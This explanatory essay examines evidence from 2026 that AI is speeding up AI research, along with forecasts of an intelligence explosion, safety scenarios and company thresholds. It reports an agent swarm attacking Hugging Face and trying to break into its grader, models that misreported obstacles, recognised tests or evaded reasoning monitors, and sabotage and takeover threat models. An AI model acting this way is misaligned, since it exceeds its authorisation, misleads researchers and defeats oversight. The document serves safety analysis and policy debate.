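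Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes how much of the speedup is due to AI. He had expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but testing it against public data convinced him. He argues that ruling out training compute as the cause does not rule out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If AI lets them test twice as many ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them twice as many chips. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the speed of progress, and the chips contribute almost half of the gain. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below 50%.

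If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful, it is reasonable to count the acceleration from those chips as AI's contribution. But an AI improving itself on a fixed supply of hardware would not get that part of the acceleration.

### Earlier findings that pointed to slower progress

Anthropic's own publications had given a more cautious picture before November. In its August risk report, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September it again reported no sustained doubling. (A doubling is also the point at which Anthropic had promised stronger safety measures.)

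The conflict with METR's estimate is smaller than it looks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the August report in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR also had scores from models that finished training after the August report, which strengthened the evidence for a doubling. The November assessment therefore resolves most of the disagreement. It is still unclear whether the doubling is sustained, because it has lasted for a year at most.

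In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's models had made no clear progress during the year on tasks taken from real research. The assessment does not settle whether he is right, because METR studied Anthropic and used tasks that are easier to grade. Both findings could be correct if models improve faster on such tasks than on real research, or if Anthropic has sped up more than OpenAI. Finding out would require the same kind of access to OpenAI and a measure of progress on less well-defined work.

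RAND's finding is consistent with METR's, because a laboratory can double its pace while people still set every research goal, as long as choosing goals takes only a small part of their time.

### Whether the pace will keep rising

METR looked for anything that might hold Anthropic back during the next 12 months, including a shortage of computing power, data or ideas for better algorithms. It found no significant obstacle but wasn't confident in that conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed this analysis from the public version. Rodriguez adds that METR couldn't rule out much faster progress within six months.

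A single doubling of the pace doesn't show whether the loop can keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that this would have required research productivity to rise almost twelvefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff now report a gain of about that size, but for a model more capable than Opus 4.8, which raises the required gain. The polls are also too weak to show that the reported gain is real.

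A doubled pace also isn't evidence that improvement is unlimited. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models are improving, and improvement can speed up a great deal even if it has a limit. If the weather company produced new versions of its program twice as fast, the program would get close to its 90% limit sooner but never pass it.

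## How likely self-improvement is, and how likely it is to run without limit

Nothing in Anthropic's records comes close to unlimited self-improvement, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that self-improvement in this strongest form is unlikely. The assumption could turn out to be true in three ways:

- A self-improvement loop never starts, because AI doesn't get good enough at AI research for one improvement to help produce the next.
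- A loop starts and fades. Better AI helps to build better AI, but the work gets harder faster than the help grows.
- A loop starts and accelerates, then meets a ceiling.

These outcomes would lead to very different futures. If no loop starts, AI will improve only as fast as people can improve it. A loop that accelerates could make AI far more capable than any person before it reaches a limit. An argument for one outcome may not support the others.

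### The lack of past explosions

One reason to expect no loop is Karnofsky's remark, in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, that self-improving algorithms had led to few "explosions" in software by 2012. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book, the economist Robin Hanson had pointed out that loops of this general kind are ordinary, since people use tools to improve other tools, sometimes in a circle. For two centuries, for example, people have used lathes to cut the parts for more accurate lathes, without causing an explosion.

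This record is weaker evidence than it seems. By Amdahl's law, a program that instantly does half of the work in a research project doubles the project's speed, while one that instantly does 99% speeds it up a hundredfold. Software could therefore gradually take over research over decades with little visible effect until near the end, when most of the speedup would come, so someone who expected an explosion would not have expected one by 2012.

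*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of how researchers were using AI in January 2026. Some people saw the first stages of Good's feedback loop. Others saw an ordinary change of tools, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

The evidence since then favours the first view. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used an estimate that AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive. He calculated that overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs chips, and that this was too little for an intelligence explosion. He suggested watching whether the next one or two large models scored above the earlier trend. Anthropic's did, and METR's November estimates put the speedup from AI at about 1.7. The two figures come from different methods,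 so part of the increase may not be real. Still, AI seems to have become more helpful in six months than a new programming language usually would.

Few researchers seem to believe that a loop will never start. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 26% thought that recursive self-improvement already existed, and three people (3%) thought it would never happen. The sample is small, but the result fits METR's findings. By late 2026, Karnofsky's observation had become a poor reason to expect no loop at all, unless "loop" means one that runs without people. No loop has yet produced an explosion, however.

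### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. But he doubts that self-improving AI would then quickly become orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average person. His argument supports the view that a self-improvement loop would start and then fade.

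Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. Most defenders of the hypothesis therefore assume that the growth rate itself rises. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

World population once seemed to grow like this. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. The actual figure is a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. A defender of the hypothesis therefore has to show that rapid growth will continue while intelligence increases by many orders of magnitude, not just that AI is improving at an accelerating rate now.

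Thorstad expects self-improvement to slow down because good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of research on them fell 18-fold. Thorstad also argues that one part that is hard to improve can hold back a system even as its other parts get better. He considers explosive growth so implausible to begin with that only very strong evidence could make it credible, and he thinks nobody has supplied that evidence.

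The chip example also supports the case that self-improvement could accelerate. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. To maintain that pace while research productivity fell 18-fold, the industry had to increase its research effort about 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. Chip capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, so *r* was about 5. In the growth model, a fully automated loop with an *r* this high would accelerate even as ideas became much harder to find. For AI software, though, some published estimates of *r* are below 1 and others are above it.

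In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky takes the growth of our ancestors' brains as a sign that the returns on extra brain size rose over time, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved. But this is one lineage, and what helped it survive and reproduce is a poor guide to the returns on AI research.

The hypothesis Thorstad attacks is also more extreme than what many people now mean by an intelligence explosion. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Such an explosion could end after a year or two, well short of a thousandfold increase in intelligence, so this weaker hypothesis needs less evidence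 than the one Thorstad attacks.

Growth could be slow even if ideas didn't get harder to find. *Why AI may not foom* argues that an AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers together would progress at the same rate as they do, and would take decades to double its own intelligence. Decades now looks too long, since software efficiency alone has been rising severalfold a year. But matching today's researchers still isn't enough for an intelligence explosion. The AI must also multiply the research effort, for example by running many more copies of itself.

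### How far the evidence of 2026 answers him

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks a doubled pace is more significant than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on algorithms. If AI doubles overall progress and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. She allows for two to three times.
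2. Better algorithms take both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, she guesses that AI now multiplies research labour about tenfold.

If this is right, AI's help has so far grown fast enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But she derives the tenfold figure from METR's estimate, so it is not independent evidence for it. Anthropic's staff report a similar gain, but METR gave those reports little weight.

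Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that readers might draw. One is that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, and he thinks the assessment strongly supports this. The other is that progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research, with no increase in chips. Here he finds only moderate support, because the loop has three links and the evidence bears mostly on the first:

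- Better AI provides more research labour. This link is much stronger than he had thought.
- More labour adds to the total research effort. This looks only slightly stronger. Anthropic's progress counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in chips, but a shortage of chips could still limit the speedup to several times today's pace.
- More research effort produces better AI. This link looks a bit stronger, because some of the recent progress seems to have come more easily than expected.

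Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way", so Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is almost as strong as before. His demand for evidence that growth will last is even less weakened, because Anthropic has had about one year at double speed and the hypothesis he disputes requires growth over many orders of magnitude.

### Multiplying the conditions

Another reason to doubt an explosion is that it needs several conditions to all hold. We can find the probability that they do by multiplying the probability of each condition, given that the earlier ones hold. The next table uses invented percentages to do this for one possible outcome, in which AI makes ten years of progress in a single year before 2040.

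| Condition | Probability if the earlier conditions hold | Probability that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all AI research | 80% | 80% |
| People or AI systems keep the loop running | 90% | 72% |
| *r* is above 1 | 50% | 36% |
| No shortage of chips, data or time holds the loop back | 50% | 18% |
| Nobody stops it | 70% | about 13% |

A tool can meet the second condition as long as somebody keeps asking for the next version. These numbers give a 28% chance that the loop never starts, a 54% chance that it starts and fades, and a 5% chance that somebody stops it. The remaining 13% is the chance of an explosion, which might still reach a limit later.

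People often estimate each condition by itself and then multiply. This gives the wrong answer if the conditions depend on one another. For example, a new way of learning from small experiments might raise *r* and also reduce the need for chips. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, *r* has a 90% chance of being above 1, and there is a separate 90% chance that no shortage holds the loop back. If it is hard, both chances are 10%. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that both hold is now

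½ × 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41%

and not 25%. The probability of an explosion rises from 13% to 21%.

Dependence between the conditions can also lower the result. The faster AI improves, the more reason companies and governments have to stop it. If the chance that nobody stops it is 40% instead of 70% when all the other conditions hold, the 21% falls to 12%. OpenAI already paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

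The number of conditions in the chain is a poor guide to how likely the outcome is. Five conditions at 90% each give a combined probability of 59%, and five at 50% give 3%. A sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting one condition into several and treating them as independent. The chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, if *r* is slightly below 1, income from AI might still buy enough chips to keep progress accelerating.

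METR's assessment mainly affects the first condition. If we raise that condition's probability from 80% to 95% in the original table, the overall probability rises only from 13% to 15%. If we also raise the chance that *r* is above 1 from 50% to 60%, the overall probability becomes 18%. So someone can become much more confident that AI will soon do its own research but only a little more confident that an explosion will follow.

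### What the forecasts predict

Published forecasts are about different parts of this chain. In May 2026, Jack Clark put the probability that AI research and development will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%, as Lermen (2026) reports. This won't happen if laboratories still have people approve new models, even if AI does everything else. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated researcher is a goal rather than a forecast. The company says it is "making strong progress" towards it, according to The Indian Express.

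The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach two levels. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every task. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the first level in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

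Chan and colleagues make predictions about automation and acceleration. On automation, Stan reports that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. On acceleration, Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports that in some models, progress becomes ten times as fast within a year and a half of full automation.

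Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) lists several things that the same researchers say could prevent this: shortages of data and computing power, models that cheat or ignore instructions, and training runs that take three months or more. With runs that long, a year's progress in five weeks would have to come from changes that don't require a new full-sized run, or from many overlapping runs. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, according to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo*.

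Two larger surveys give later dates. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the analysis covered 1,580 people and that researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

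| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI research and development without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI completes research projects that take months | Mid-2028, on tentative extrapolations |
| Chan and colleagues | AI progress becomes ten times as fast | About 1.5 years after full automation, if nothing prevents it |
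| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence exists | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 |

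The last two rows come from the same survey and describe nearly the same event, but their dates are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts doesn't know why. Answers can evidently depend a great deal on the question's wording, so a difference of a few years between two forecasts may mean nothing. The trend within one question is more informative. Researchers' median date for machines doing every task moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

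Since 2016, AI Impacts has also asked researchers directly about an intelligence explosion. The researchers read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. They then rate how likely the argument is to be broadly correct. In earlier rounds, about half gave it an even chance or better.

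Interviews suggest that opinions depend partly on where people work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer of AI, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies, who see unreleased models but may have a stake in rapid progress. The sample favours people who already take the idea seriously, because the interviewers found some of them by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

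### Revisions after METR's assessment

Several forecasters changed their dates within two weeks of METR's November assessment. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Eli Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one before 2029. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November.

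The AI Futures group then predicted the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste, an AI's skill at choosing which ideas to pursue, gave July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report gave mid-2028. Running the group's full model and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027. These results rely on much of the same information from Anthropic, so they support one another less than they seem to. The group also couldn't confidently explain why its earlier forecast had been wrong.

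The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar change. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. His evidence includes METR's result and AI's progress in subjects where a computer can check the answers.

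Other forecasters changed their forecasts less. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argues that anyone who believed the companies' statements should have updated months earlier. Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures group that an intelligence explosion will happen.

Many of these revisions rely largely on one assessment, and outsiders can't check most of its evidence. If the assessment is wrong, many of the new forecasts will be wrong for the same reason. The two larger surveys don't take the assessment into account because their respondents answered before it came out, which may partly explain their later dates.

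### Whether anyone has forecast unlimited improvement

The forecasts in the table are about automation, in which AI takes over the work of researchers or other professionals, or acceleration, in which progress becomes several times faster. None is about improvement without limit. Every forecast could be correct even if AI stopped improving after it had outperformed every human expert or made ten years of progress in one year.

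The definition Field and colleagues gave their interviewees comes closest to describing unlimited self-improvement. It describes AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself without people. But it doesn't rule out the process running out of improvements.

Forecasters also have a practical reason to avoid the question, because there is no date on which they could confirm that improvement will never stop, whereas Clark's prediction can be checked at the end of 2028.

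Unlimited self-improvement is a kind of recursive self-improvement, so it can't be more likely than recursive self-improvement. Suppose someone thinks recursive self-improvement has a 70% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 2% chance of having no ceiling. Their probability of unlimited self-improvement is then 1.4%. If new evidence raises the 70% to 95% but doesn't change the 2%, that probability rises only to 1.9%.

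No such rule applies to unlimited improvement and an intelligence explosion, because either can happen without the other. An explosion can stop at a ceiling, and in the growth model even a loop with *r* below 1 eventually passes every level. So improvement could continue forever in some of the 54% of cases in which the invented loop fades, though it might take centuries to get far.

Unlimited self-improvement can't be more likely than recursive self-improvement, but this upper bound approaches 100% and becomes less useful as the evidence for recursive self-improvement gets stronger. The probability of unlimited improvement then depends almost entirely on whether there is a ceiling. If a system can only ever reach a finite amount of matter and energy, there is a ceiling, however likely recursive self-improvement is to begin.

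## What these forecasts imply for safety

Even if AI's abilities have a limit, AI could become dangerous long before reaching it. Safety therefore depends less on whether improvement ever stops than on how fast it happens and whether people keep control of it.

### Four ways the process could go

People can direct the self-improvement loop or leave it to AI systems, and in either case the gains can fade or accelerate. The entries in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

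| Loop | Warning | Who holds the power | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-directed, gains fade | Years | Several competing companies and their governments | Hasty approval, or misuse by customers |
| Human-directed, gains accelerate | Months | The leaders of one company | The operator gains unchecked power |
| Autonomous, gains fade | Months or years | The operator, whose staff understand less and less of the system | A hidden fault, or an agent that exceeds its task |
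| Autonomous, gains accelerate | Weeks or months | The operator at first, later perhaps nobody | People lose control |

If people direct the self-improvement loop and AI doubles the pace of research for a year before the easy improvements run out, competitors catch up, so no company dominates. Governments can also see what each model does before a much stronger one arrives. The most likely failures are familiar from other industries. A company might cut its testing short to beat a rival to market, or a customer might use a model to commit fraud.

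If the gains accelerate instead, a short lead in time becomes a large lead in capability. At ten times the old pace, a company three months ahead of its rivals is ahead by what used to be two and a half years of progress. Its leaders might have better cyber weapons and strategic advice than anyone else, including their own government. People still approve every version of the AI, but no one outside the company has a say.

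When an AI improves itself autonomously, even with shrinking gains, it may adopt hundreds of changes that nobody has read, and its operator may find out too late. One of those changes may contain a serious fault, or the system may act without its operator's authorisation. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test without being asked, and tried to break into the program that graded their work, though the damage was small. When capability rises slowly, people have time to find out what went wrong before a stronger system does the same thing.

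Acceleration leaves investigators less time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that a more capable swarm that behaved this badly could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If an autonomous loop were accelerating, the system might advance several generations before investigators finished their report. The operator would still own the computers but would need AI to explain what the system was doing.

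Progress speeds up at first whether or not the gains will last, so nobody can tell at the outset which will happen. If progress keeps accelerating, there may be too little time to respond once the records show it. Operators therefore have to prepare for sustained acceleration before they know whether it will happen.

### What keeping the system a tool removes

A tool has no goals of its own, so it has no reason to resist being switched off or hide its faults during testing. It also can't act without approval. If OpenAI's agents had only been able to suggest commands to a person, they could not have attacked Hugging Face without that person's agreement. These protections last only as long as the system remains a tool, and competition gives operators a reason to turn it into an agent.

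Fast progress is dangerous even when the AI is a tool. Suppose a company needs six months to build stronger protection against theft of its models. If progress is ten times faster than normal, its models will advance as much in those six months as they normally would in five years, and the protection may be too weak by the time it is ready.

Errors can also pass from one version to the next without any bad intention. Suppose the weather company's third version writes a program that tidies the test records, and the program drops every day when a weather station stopped reporting. Storms often knock out stations, so the test now leaves out many of the worst storms. The company adopts each later version because it scores better on the test, even though the new version forecasts storms less accurately. Going back one version doesn't help, because the fault is in the test.

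OpenAI describes the same danger in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released in November 2026. According to the passage thezvi quotes, a model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data, put weaknesses into research software or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such work may look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but still undermine the safety of later models. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, points out that research agents have access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence the systems that came after it.

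The danger from the operator may be greater with a tool than with an agent, because a perfectly obedient system never refuses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* raises the possibility that self-improving AI could design biological weapons that no human has contemplated. A tool could do this as well as an agent could, if its operator asked. People who seek power normally need the help of many others, some of whom may refuse or tell the police. A sufficiently capable tool could replace much of that help.

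Human approval protects the public only if the people who give it must also follow rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, recommends that developers of highly capable AI restrict what their own staff, including the chief executive, can do with it.

### Whether a low probability justifies preparation

The argument that self-improvement is unlikely, so we should prepare for other risks, is most plausible if "self-improvement" means an intelligence explosion. If it means improvement without limit, the premise is probably true but has little to do with safety, because none of the four failures requires it. If it means any recursive improvement at all, the premise is hard to defend now that METR thinks AI has helped to double the pace at Anthropic.

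Even then, the conclusion doesn't follow from the low probability alone. Preparation is worth its cost if

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the event, *L* is the loss it would cause, *s* is the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and *C* is the cost of preparing. Suppose an uncontrolled explosion would cost $10 trillion and a programme of preparation costs $1 billion.

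| Probability | Share of the loss prevented | Expected saving | Worth $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | $10 billion | Yes |
| 1% | 0.1% | $100 million | No |
| 0.001% | 10% | $10 million | No |
| 33% | 0.01% | $330 million | No |

If the programme would prevent 10% of the loss, it is worth paying for as long as the probability is above 0.1%. If it would prevent almost nothing, it is a waste of money even at 33%. Rodriguez reports that Buck Shlegeris gives roughly that chance to AI companies building superintelligence within a year, and that he thinks AIs would then probably take over. People who disagree about the probability may therefore still agree about a particular measure, and a shared estimate of the probability doesn't settle whether the measure would work.

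This arithmetic can also mislead. There is no obvious way to measure the loss from human extinction, so anyone who sets it high enough can justify preparing for an event with a one-in-a-billion chance. Nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably, and the same reasoning would justify preparing for countless other remote disasters. The arithmetic is most useful when the probability is high enough to estimate and somebody has proposed a specific precaution.

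The opposing case is that money, researchers and political attention are limited. If another $1 billion programme would almost certainly prevent $15 billion of fraud committed with today's AI, a government that can afford only one programme should choose that one over one with an expected saving of $10 billion. The government could also count the frauds each year and change the programme if it wasn't working, whereas nobody can test a defence against an intelligence explosion in advance. Some critics add that warnings about future AI are good publicity for the companies that sell it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes Anthropic's warnings as a repeat of those the industry has been making since 2019.

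This is a strong objection to measures that would help only in an explosion, but many measures would help even without one. If better protection against theft prevents $2 billion of ordinary losses, it is worth its $1 billion cost even if there is no chance of an explosion. The risks are also connected. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control as risks of advanced AI, and argues that automated research could amplify all three. A government that prepares only for those risks still needs to know how fast AI is improving, because that determines how long it has to prepare.

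### OpenAI's levels

Companies use thresholds to turn such forecasts into plans. A threshold is a level of capability, chosen in advance, at which a company has said that it will take stronger precautions. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined two levels for AI self-improvement:

- **High:** The model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each of them had an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.
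- **Critical:** The model can fully automate AI research. Either it is a better research scientist than any human, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months.

OpenAI's High level describes a very good assistant in a human-directed loop. At the Critical level, the loop could be autonomous, and OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified strong enough safeguards.

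OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Astra is the first model OpenAI has released outside the company with a High rating for self-improvement. Sol is below that level. The system card describes five tests:

- finding out why real OpenAI research experiments failed, from their code and logs
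- writing a small program that performs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip
- reducing the time it takes to train a small language model
- improving a trained model at a particular task, within a fixed budget
- training a model on data from a machine learning competition and ranking it against reference solutions

thezvi describes Astra's score for speeding up training as a huge jump. All five tests set the model a definite problem, and none asks it to choose what to study. They can therefore support a High rating but say little about how close Astra is to Critical. thezvi considers them good enough when OpenAI combines them with what its staff have seen in daily use. On OpenAI's own index of general capability, the gap between Astra and Sol is very small, so the different ratings depend on skills that the index barely captures.

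The card also gives reasons to be careful with the results. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI had already acknowledged in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. A researcher who relies on such a model has to check both the experiment and the model's account of it.

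### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated research. Its models might be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Or progress might accelerate dramatically, which requires three things:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
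2. It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally contribute a threefold gain in a year, together they produce a ninefold gain. Over two years that becomes 81-fold, which the company would have to achieve in one. Doubling the researchers' productivity isn't enough if their experiments still have to wait for chips.

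Anthropic's threshold is easier to reach than OpenAI's Critical level, which required a fivefold speedup or a superhuman researcher. It is also harder to measure, because someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found in May that the report didn't adequately support this. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and several months of public use had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate a whole field. Relying on similarly poor evidence for stronger models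 would be risky.

By November the question was whether Anthropic had already crossed its line. After METR published its estimate of a doubling, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed, as thezvi reports. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion five days later, in documents for its stock market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the successive versions:

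| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The day before the last of these, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. That is compatible with the later statement, which is about a trend rather than a single model. Zinner explains that a company might rely on expectations because test scores come late, since the research behind a model is over before anyone can test it. A company that waits for several models to confirm an acceleration will decide too late.

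But outsiders can't check such a decision. Anthropic removed its forecasts for future models from METR's public report, and it didn't say in the filing which models it meant or how much acceleration it expects. On 5 November, Sam McCandlish promised to publish the company's own analysis in the following weeks, along with new safety measures.

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical work on AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and reports that outsiders can review. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further and include security strong enough to resist most states. Anthropic won't commit to following these alone, because it thinks less careful companies would set the pace if a careful one paused. thezvi, in *Anthropic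 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan of action and not a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic has stated its position publicly because of the threshold, but it isn't forced to slow down.

### Outside evaluators and disclosure

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI followed. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, evaluators haven't received full employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

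Evaluators inside one company can't show what is happening across the industry. Sarma and colleagues found that AI companies don't systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI's ideas. Regular figures on all three would help governments distinguish the four kinds of loop. The third would be especially useful, because an AI that supplies the ideas has taken over more of the research than one that only writes the code. Companies may object that these figures would help their rivals, which is also Anthropic's reason for cutting METR's report. They could publish broad ranges, or give exact figures only to a regulator.

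### A slower pace

Amodei also argued for slowing the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He rejects a complete stop, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

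*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that the speed limit might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic will itself wait 14 days as an experiment, though it can still use the model for safety research during that time. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

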